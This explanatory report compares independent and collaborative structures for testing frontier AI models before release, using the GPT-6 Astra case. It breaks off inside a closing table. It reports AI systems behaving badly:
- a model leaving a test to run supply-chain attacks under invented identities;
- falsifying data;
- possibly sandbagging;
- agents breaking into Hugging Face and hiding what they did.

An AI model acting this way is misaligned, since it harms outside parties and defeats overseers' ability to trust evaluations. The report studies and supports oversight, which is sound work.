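# Independent and collaborative structures for testing frontier AI models before release

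## How frontier models are tested before release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, its developer (the company that trained it) runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards limit harmful use. Developers also let some outsiders, including nonprofits, security firms and government institutes, test their unreleased models.

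People disagree about how much say outside evaluators should have over a model's release. In an independent structure, the developer would neither choose nor control the evaluator, and the evaluator's results would determine whether the model is released. In a collaborative structure, evaluators plan and run tests with the developer, and sometimes with organisations that will buy the model, but the developer usually decides whether to release it.

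### One model, from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because OpenAI published a long account of how it tested the model.

During training, a developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. Each later test is run on a particular checkpoint, which may differ slightly from the version customers get. Astra needed precautions even during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company paused some of the training for two weeks in the summer to harden its infrastructure. The company later concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and build ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

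A developer's staff use a new model before anyone else does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model, the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints and monitored all work in which the model used tools. Astra models also had to pass internal alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within what people intend, before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

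Outside evaluators usually start after this, when a checkpoint is nearly finished and the release date is close. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had a near-final version of Astra for three days. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, said that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. In principle, evaluators test the model, the developer fixes the problems they find, and the evaluators test again, but those who start in the last two weeks have little time for more than one round.

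The company then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. The public summary of that report includes outsiders' results.

OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak access programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Testing and corrections continued after the launch. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original run.

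### What the tests look for

Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could help someone do serious harm. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that require a model to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Some of Astra's successes relied on previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

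Other tests measure safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that block harmful answers, and monitoring of users' activity. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, gave a safeguarded version of Astra a mixture of harmful and harmless biology requests. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Both numbers matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests but be useless to biologists.

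The remaining tests measure how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulation in which Astra faced a difficult cybersecurity exercise. Previous attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool's responses, so no real system was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and took malicious actions, including supply-chain attacks, which insert harmful code into software that other people depend on. In some cases it first invented identities and made honest contributions to a project to win the trust of the people who ran it. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500 runs.

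A small change in wording cut the rate of bad behaviour by a factor of about thirty, so either number alone would be a poor guide to how Astra acts in general. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to generalise results beyond the specific settings of a test.

### Elicitation and evaluation awareness

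A capability test only shows what the model did under the conditions of the test. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better tools, more time or additional training. If the evaluator does this badly, the score will be too low, and a determined attacker may later get more out of the model. OpenAI therefore treats its own results and those of its outside testers as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

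Astra's cyber results suggest that testing effort might matter a lot. OpenAI's own experts had the model attack a hardened browser, let it run up to 64 subordinate agents, and gave it no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had one that worked on the official release. Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. The targets differed, so the comparison is loose, but an outside evaluator with a few days and a smaller computing budget could easily miss what a 41-hour run finds.

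Safeguards also interfere with capability tests, because refusing to answer looks the same as not knowing. Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%, on a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Counting its refusals as correct answers raised its score to 90%. Evaluators therefore ask for a version with safeguards removed, often called a "helpful-only" model, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. They may also ask the developer to switch off the filters around the model. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only checkpoint of Astra and turned the filters off for the capability tests.

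To test safeguards, an evaluator needs the exact configuration that customers will get, but developers often keep changing it until the last moment. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in the model's cyber safeguards. UK AISI was unable to verify the final version, a problem that Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticized, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

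Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a harder problem because it may change how the model behaves. Apollo Research found signs of it in the written reasoning of 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given how often Astra showed awareness and how short the testing window was, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

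A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make bad results ambiguous. In UK AISI's supply-chain simulation, Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognized the simulation, those 60 runs are much weaker evidence that it would attack a real target. UK AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the results.

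More realistic tests seem to reduce evaluation awareness. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' own coding work with Astra in place of the original model, and found evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them. That is far below Apollo's figure, although the tasks and settings were different. Outside testers would need the developer's records of real use to run this kind of test.

### Who does the testing

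Developers do most of the testing themselves. Few other organisations do it. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR he estimates there are a few dozen worldwide. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is the best-known nonprofit evaluator. SecureBio is another, and Apollo Research does similar specialist work on deception. The commercial evaluators include Irregular and Gray Swan, which tests how well models resist attack. The consultancy Accenture, a much larger firm, joined them in September 2026, when Anthropic picked it for an embedded assessment, in which evaluators get access much like an employee's.

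The two government bodies that matter most are UK AISI and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

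Buyers also test models, usually to find out whether a model is good at their own work. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, tried Astra early. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes Harvey's praise for how it handles legal documents. Such a buyer may notice failures that a weapons expert would never look for, but it has no particular reason to check whether the model can hack into a bank.

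Auditors classify testing by the tester's relationship to the developer. In first-party testing, a developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, the tester has a contract with the developer, as when a security firm is hired to attack a model's safeguards. In third-party testing, the tester has no such contract and is independent of the developer. In practice, AI companies and journalists use "third-party" for almost anyone outside the company. OpenAI, for instance, applied the term to four private firms that looked for ways around Astra's safeguards, although it had arranged the work itself and already knew the firms from earlier launches.

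Third-party testing in the strict sense mostly happens after release, when anyone can access the model. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, consulted 49 experts, and found that researchers who discovered a flaw often did not know where to report it or had to file the same report several times. Before release, outsiders can't test a model unless the developer shares it. Even METR, which takes no payment from AI companies beyond subsidised use of their models, needs their permission to test a model at that stage.

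### A short history

In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. These were among the first outside tests of their kind, but such testing did not immediately become routine. In 2024 critics complained that developers barely used outside evaluators. METR appeared to have had no special access since those two tests, and the critics could find only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluation body before release, in which Google DeepMind gave UK AISI limited access. They also objected that having experts try out a model for ten hours or so was no substitute for test suites that had taken specialists thousands of hours to build. Anthropic, for its part, said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support from its own staff.

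In November 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the predecessor of CAISI, published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 36% of the apprentice-level cyber tasks. It fell short of human experts on biology research questions, but beat them in some cases when it had specialist software. The evaluators also used jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to obtain answers the safeguards should have blocked.

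Outside evaluation became a political question in the summer of 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They coordinated through a hidden message board and worked to conceal what they had done, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems. It blamed the incidents on test machines left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside evaluator.

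The evaluations themselves had done damage, and in Anthropic's case an outside evaluator was involved. Politicians still supported outside testing. Within weeks the White House had settled on a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). At the end of September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, met President Trump and signed a document promising to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. That promise is also voluntary, and NPR took the document as a signal that no government regulation was coming for now.

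## The two structures and the choices that separate them

OpenAI chose the organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, gave them their checkpoints, and made the release decision itself. Many people would still call Apollo Research and SecureBio independent because neither belongs to OpenAI. "Independent" can also describe an evaluator whose findings bind the developer, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

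An independent structure requires both an evaluator that the developer neither chose nor controls and results that bind the developer. If the developer can ignore the results, the structure isn't independent in this sense, however honest and well funded the evaluator is.

In a collaborative structure, outsiders and the developer share the work, from planning the tests to interpreting the results. The developer usually keeps release authority, the power to permit, delay or stop a model's release, but the definition doesn't require this. A government could test a model jointly with its developer and still hold a veto over its release.

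Astra's testing was much closer to the collaborative structure, and OpenAI has described its practice as collaborative. In its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company reports working with the US and UK institutes, METR and Apollo, and using the results to inform its review of a model.

Some arrangements fit neither definition. For example, a regulator might appoint an evaluator that the developer has no say over, but the evaluator might then publish a report that nobody has to act on. Breaking the two structures into five choices helps to place cases like this.

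### The five choices

**Who selects and pays the evaluator.** At present, the developer usually does both. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or hires one. Hiring creates a conflict of interest, but an invited evaluator may also face limits on what it can report. Developers also have a lot of discretion over whether to involve an outside evaluator at all. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework promised outside evaluation only if OpenAI thought a deployment warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

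The company that pays for an evaluation doesn't have to choose the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to undergo an expert review at the firm's own expense. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have frontier AI companies pool money in a common assessment fund. No developer would pay its own evaluator directly, but someone would still have to assign evaluators to models.

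**Who designs the tests.** An evaluator that only runs the developer's preferred tests will mostly find what the developer already knew to look for. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and criteria for success, and to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. OpenAI, itself a developer, recommends ways to design valid outside evaluations of frontier models in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Evaluators have good reason to consider a developer's advice, because the developer often knows best how to get strong performance out of its model, but it also has the most to lose from a hard test.

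An early American arrangement shows that test design can be decided separately from the other choices. Scale AI, a private company, agreed to develop tests jointly with the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. Developers could run their models through these tests and share the results with a network of government institutes "if desired", so they could also keep the results private.

**The evaluator's access** can range from typing prompts into an ordinary interface to inspecting the model's internals, reading company documents and interviewing staff. Developers have some reason to be careful about granting access. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), people can use even an ordinary interface to extract training data, copy a model's abilities into another model, or find ways around its safeguards. Besides access, evaluators need enough computing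 power to run many tests.

The developer also lacks some of the information that matters. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish "upstream" information about how a developer built a model from "downstream" information about what happens when people use it. Organisations that deploy the model hold the downstream information, and often nobody collects it.

**Who controls the report.** Some secrecy makes sense whoever controls the report. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, advises evaluators to document their methods and the configuration they tested, but to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. A developer with a redaction right, meaning a contractual right to have information removed from an evaluator's report, can remove those same details, but can also remove embarrassing ones. Outside readers can't tell which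 kind was removed.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the company publish a summary, that the auditor attest that it is fair, and that an arbitrator settle disputes over redaction. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and to a body that oversees evaluators. The public would get a shorter statement with required sections on what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. Both proposals assume that someone other than the company can require these steps. Private contracts currently set the terms, although OpenAI has disclosed some of its confidentiality and publication terms.

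**What follows from an adverse result.** An adverse result may not lead to any action. OpenAI writes that outside assessments help to "inform" its deployment decisions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes them as a way to confirm safety claims and supplement expertise, "where appropriate". A developer could accept both descriptions and still release a model the day after receiving an alarming report.

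A duty to reply is somewhat stronger. In the version Kalkar and colleagues propose, the developer must fix the problem or give reasons for disputing it. The evaluator then retests the model, a separate panel of evaluators considers any technical dispute, and any unresolved issue stays visible in the record. A developer could meet this duty and still release the model unless someone also had the power to delay the release. A delay would hold the model back for a set time or until a retest, whereas a ban would last until the developer showed that it had solved the problem, which might never happen.

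Even a strong consequence may rarely apply if its trigger is narrow. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

### Independence and release authority

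An evaluator can be independent but have no power to make developers submit their models for testing. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, under which a state agency can designate organisations as independent verifiers if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't require any developer to use a verifier, so a designated organisation could have no unreleased models to test.

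The opposite problem, in which a body has power over a developer but relies on it for all its evidence, gets less attention. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models, but the Act is vague about what the Commission may inspect, mentioning interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed draft rules that would explicitly cover the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The institute thinks this would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access. Without such rules, a regulator might win its case only long after the model it was worried about had been released.

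Kalkar and colleagues give an example from outside frontier AI. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on a contractor, FAST Enterprises, for data about the algorithmic system it used. When the state's Auditor General asked for that data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which impeded later audits. The Auditor General had a public office and a mandate, but still couldn't get records from the agency that it didn't have.

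One remedy is to hold it against developers when they withhold information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator return a formal finding of "insufficient evidence". Such a finding has force only if it has consequences, since a developer that can release a model after a bad report can also release one after an inconclusive report.

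Companies have much more reason to influence an independent evaluator if it can block their products. Kalkar and colleagues worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own overseers, when governments create mandates before they have designed the institutions properly. That risk is a reason to design the institutions carefully, but it doesn't show that a powerless evaluator is safer from influence, since a developer can stop inviting it.

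### Four hard cases

The table compares the two structures with four arrangements that are harder to classify. The entries describe typical versions, and a particular contract or law could change any of them.

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays | Who designs the tests | Access | Who controls the report | After an adverse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent structure | Someone else selects; the developer may have to pay | Evaluator | Enough to support a decision, ideally by legal right | Evaluator or regulator | Delay or ban |
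| Collaborative structure | Usually the developer | Evaluator and developer, sometimes with buyers | Whatever the developer agrees to | Set by contract, often with a redaction right | Usually nothing binding |
| Nonprofit with employee-like access | Developer invites; donors may pay | Mostly the nonprofit | Internal systems, documents and staff | Nonprofit, subject to any redaction right | Criticism, perhaps a reply |
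| Government agency with early access | Developer agrees to take part; taxpayers pay | Agency, sometimes with the developer | Unreleased model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Agency, within the terms of its agreement | Advice to the developer |
| Developer's own tests | Developer | Developer | Everything | Developer | Delay or cancellation, if the developer chooses |
| Buyer that requires a test | Buyer sets the condition; either side may pay | Buyer or its chosen evaluator | What the developer will give to win the sale | Buyer and developer, by contract | Lost sale |

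The nonprofit may have the best evidence of any outsider. METR's access at Anthropic is the closest real example. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving embedded evaluators "employee-like" privileges, so this case will probably become more common. The case still belongs with the collaborative structure, because the developer granted the access and keeps the release decision. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedding will make evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal. They may be right, but an outsider who can only use the public interface is also working on the developer's terms, and learns much less.

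A government agency such as CAISI sees an unreleased model because the developer agreed to share it. If the agency has no legal power to block the release, the developer can go ahead over its objections, so this arrangement is also collaborative. The agency still looks more powerful than a nonprofit, and it doesn't depend on the developer for its budget. Giving it a veto would change who has authority over the release, but the tests could stay the same.

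A developer that stops its own model is the most awkward case. Its test results affect the release, but no outside evaluator is involved, so the case fits neither structure. OpenAI reportedly shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal safety tests. Brundage and colleagues don't count internal audit teams as independent, even when those teams have some separation from the people building the product. Executives who stop a release over a bad result can relax the standard a month later without outside approval.

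When a buyer refuses to purchase an untested model, that sale depends on the test result, though the developer can still sell to everyone else. If the buyer also picks the evaluator, the arrangement resembles a small private version of the independent structure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. This approach is limited because buyers mainly test for what matters to their own work, as Harvey did in its trial of Astra.

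### How researchers define and measure independence

Brundage and colleagues define independence mostly by the auditor's relationships. Their auditors would be third parties with no direct financial stake in the company, free from commercial and political influence, and free to choose their own methods. The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 AEF-1 standard covers the conditions of a particular evaluation, including sufficient access, computing power and time, and control over the analysis. Neither includes power over a release in its definition of independence.

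*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) gives a more demanding definition. It defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and publish what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep testing. An evaluator that can publish whatever it likes does not meet this definition if its free computing credits are about to run out.

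Their framework is called PAAI, for Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. Power has two parts. Design authority is control over what the evaluators test and how they score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the evaluation needs. Access covers the terms on which evaluators get those resources. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the setting where people will use the system.

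Adan and colleagues applied PAAI to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion. Only two projects rated high on independence: a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, and SAfriSenti, a South African university project that classified the sentiment of tweets. Both teams controlled the design and the infrastructure. Four projects rated partial. Africans led their design, but outsiders controlled some or all of the infrastructure. The researchers rated Kenya's AI Safety Institute "none" in one international exercise and "minimal" in another. They gave the other four projects no overall rating, because two had no African author in a design or analysis role and two didn't run any models.

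Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly circular, because their definition of independence includes the ability to run tests. In the cases, no project that controlled only the design was rated above partial independence.

The high ratings need careful interpretation, because Sunbird trained the models it tested and SAfriSenti's researchers adapted existing ones. Both could still rate highly because PAAI measures whether evaluators depend on others for resources, and Adan and colleagues treat separation from the developer as an additional matter. Brundage and colleagues would not call a team that tests its own model an independent auditor. Uhura, which was rated partial, is the closer parallel to frontier testing, because an African research community used this benchmark to test OpenAI and Anthropic models. Its team designed the evaluation,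 but OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors, and the providers could have ended the team's access.

Adan and colleagues then checked whether poverty alone explained the pattern. They coded the roles of ten government institutes in three international joint testing exercises held in 2024 and 2025, which gave them 29 records. Singapore and the UK led parts of all three exercises and ran models in each. There was no record of Kenya's or Canada's institute running a model in any of them. Since Canada is rich, national income can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either institute wanted a bigger role, and a missing record doesn't prove that an institute never ran a test.

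Kenya's part in the third exercise shows that an evaluator can help write a test without controlling it. Its staff built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili, but they had no control over the scorer. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this division of work caused the errors.

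The next planned use of PAAI is on outside evaluators in high-income countries. Astra's testers would probably be rated partial at best, because even those who designed their own tests depended on OpenAI for the model and the time to study it. The coding does not cover release authority. None of the five capability-benchmarking projects in the African sample documented access to a model before its release, so their evidence on other companies' models came after those companies had decided to release them.

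## What it means for a test result to decide a release

A test result can decide a release only if someone has settled beforehand which results would block it. Otherwise, the people who want to launch the model can find a reason to call almost any score acceptable.

A release rule consists of a threshold set in advance, a test that shows whether the model has crossed it, and a consequence. In an invented example, a government institute tests a version of a model with its safeguards switched off. If that version breaks into a simulated company network in more than 10% of attempts, the developer may not release the model until the institute has tried and failed to get around the safeguards. Even a rule this simple needs more detail, such as which checkpoint the institute tests, how much effort it may put into elicitation, and what happens if the developer hands over the model too late for the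 institute to finish.

Developers sometimes publish results without any threshold. OpenAI once wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) objected that the company hadn't explained how it reached this conclusion or which results would have changed it.

### What a threshold can measure

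A threshold can refer to the computing power used to train a model, to what the model can do, or to the risk of releasing it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using computing power only to pick out models that need a closer look, because it is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The EU's AI Act uses it this way, placing extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^25 operations but not banning the model.

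Capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber, relate more closely to harm, but risk thresholds are the most direct because they limit the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Regulators in other industries rely on risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, the operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

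Nobody can estimate the risks of a frontier model with anything like that precision. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and base their decisions mainly on those capability thresholds. They think risk estimates should inform decisions but are too unreliable to determine them.

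### Binding rules, presumptions and advice

A model that crosses a threshold may still be released. Anthropic's safety policy required stronger safeguards once a model passed certain capability thresholds. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company hadn't established that the model had passed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but couldn't rule it out. It released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Doubt counted against the developer, which is a good feature in a release rule. But Anthropic had written the rule itself, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the model needed.

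How much a result decides depends on how the developer may respond to it. Suppose a rule had limited malicious actions to 1% of runs in UK AISI's supply-chain simulation, where GPT-6 Astra took such actions in about 12%. A binding rule would have required OpenAI to hold the model back. If the rule had created only a presumption against release, OpenAI could have tried to rebut it by citing the clearer instructions that nearly eliminated the behaviour, or Astra's suspicions about the environment. Someone would then have had to judge whether those reasons were good enough. In reality the finding was advisory, and OpenAI published it and released the model.

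The strength of a presumption depends on who judges the reasons for overriding it. If the developer judges its own reasons, the presumption amounts to advice and adds paperwork. If a regulator or an outside panel judges them, the developer can still get a mistaken result corrected, though this takes time. Koessler and colleagues mention an arrangement of this sort, in which a company whose model crosses a threshold must notify a regulator that either can veto the release or must give permission for it. A rule can also combine thresholds, with a ban on release above the highest and a presumption against release between that and a lower one.

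Nearly all test results from outside evaluators are currently only advisory. In November 2026 OpenAI promised four evaluators "deep access" to its internal models and systems, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described plans for public reports but no power for the evaluators over releases. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) reviewed 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 211 adverse findings about particular models or developers. It found some documented effect on policy for 40 of those findings, and binding action for one.

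### The argument for an independent decision

One argument for letting an outside tester's result decide a release under a fixed rule depends on four premises: the developer gains from releasing its model, the outside tester does not, the test measures the risk well enough to act on, and a rule fixed in advance produces better decisions than judging each model individually. Someone who agrees that developers are biased can still reject this argument if they doubt any of the other three premises.

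A developer stands to gain from a release. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But developers also lose when their models cause harm. That same month, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and what the state's attorney general described as dozens of other incidents. So a developer has selfish reasons to hold back a dangerous model, but these reasons are weakest for the worst outcomes. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and most of the damage from a large cyberattack or an engineered epidemic would fall on people who had never bought its product.

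Outside testers have interests too. Some take money from the developers they test, which may tempt them to soften their findings. Leicht describes the opposite pressure in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. Evaluators have a reason to prioritise findings about a model's frightening new abilities, because those findings do well in the media. An agency with a veto could also be overcautious, because people would blame it for a disaster it let through, but hardly anyone would notice the benefits of a model it wrongly held back.

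A tester is probably less biased than the developer because its income doesn't rise with sales of the model, but any bias it has matters more when its results are binding. A developer can discount an exaggerated warning that is only advice, whereas a binding one keeps a safe model off the market. Leicht would separate the firms that run evaluations from the people who argue for requiring them, with government institutes and civil society groups directing the firms' work.

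The premise that tests measure the risk well enough looks like the weakest of the four. According to Transformer, OpenAI admitted in Astra's system card that it would probably not notice if the model covertly underperformed on tests. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes UK AISI's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. If the evidence is this poor, it seems strange to let it decide a release automatically.

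Defenders of a binding rule have two decent replies. First, the developer would rely on the same poor tests, so leaving the decision to it doesn't improve the evidence. Second, a bad result can be informative even when a good one isn't. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. A model can't do that by luck, and if it had covertly underperformed, its true ability would be even higher than its score. But a dangerous capability doesn't by itself make a release dangerous. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute had disabled the cyber safeguards, so its results don't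 reflect how the public version performs.

Poor tests may even be a reason to hold models back. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that testing regimes put the burden of proof on the wrong party, since companies may proceed until a third party demonstrates a danger. AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has called for an international authority modelled on drug control, which would require companies to submit evidence of benefits and possible harms before release, according to Libnanews' *AI* (2026). But hardly any frontier model could meet a strict version of this standard with today's tests. If OpenAI had had to prove that GPT-6 Astra was aligned, Apollo Research's inconclusive results wouldn't have been enough, even if the model was aligned.

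A developer can decide releases by a fixed rule or case by case. Koessler and colleagues give two good reasons to commit to a rule in advance. A company has strong incentives to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable, and it may commission an estimate and then do nothing with it. A threshold makes both harder. But AI changes quickly enough to make a threshold obsolete within months. A rule written in the summer of 2026 might have treated solving Zero Energy as a sign of danger that was still far off, but by December two of OpenAI's released models could solve it.

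A known threshold also gives the developer a target. If a high score would delay the release, the developer can submit a checkpoint that does badly on the test, put little effort into elicitation, or train the model to fail on the kinds of task the evaluator uses. If the rule concerns behaviour, the developer can train the model on situations that resemble the test until it behaves well in those and perhaps nowhere else. Some training towards a threshold is what the rule is meant to encourage, because a developer that really removes a model's ability to help make a weapon has made it safer. The evaluator has to distinguish this from training that only changes the score.

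Evaluators can publish the threshold but keep the test items secret, replace them regularly, do their own elicitation, and check whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar settings. But if the items are secret, outsiders can't check whether the test is any good, and a developer that fails may not learn enough to fix the problem. Every retest also reveals a little more about the items. Where a rule depends on risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators verify them, or breaking a risk into steps and asking different assessors to estimate each. An assessor who estimates only how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen is less able to steer the overall estimate towards a desired answer.

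These objections seem to narrow the argument's conclusion. A clearly bad result from an outside tester should create a presumption against release, and someone other than the developer should judge the rebuttal. The argument gives much less support to a rule under which every score automatically approves or blocks a release.

### When does the better test lose?

An independent evaluator may have to work with less access than one that cooperates with the developer. Whether the independent evaluator's binding result is still worth having depends on how often the developer sets aside the findings of a joint test. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off.

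Suppose an independent test with narrow access catches 60% of unsafe models, and its results are binding. Suppose also that a joint test with fuller access catches 85%, but someone softens or overrides a share *b* of its adverse findings. The joint test then stops 0.85(1 − *b*) of unsafe models, which is less than the independent test's 60% once *b* exceeds 1 − 0.60/0.85, or about 29%.

Suppose 5% of models are unsafe. The independent test misses 40% of them, or 2% of all models. If *b* is 10%, the joint test stops 76.5% of the unsafe models and misses the rest, about 1.2% of all models. If *b* is 50%, it stops only 42.5% of the unsafe models and misses the rest, about 2.9% of all models.

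Tests also raise false alarms. Say that the independent test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and that the joint test wrongly flags 5% because the developer can help to explain odd results. Assume too that the developer overrides correct and mistaken findings equally often. For 1,000 models, of which 50 are unsafe, the results are:

| | Independent test | Joint test, *b* = 10% | Joint test, *b* = 50% |
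|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models stopped | 30 | about 38 | about 21 |
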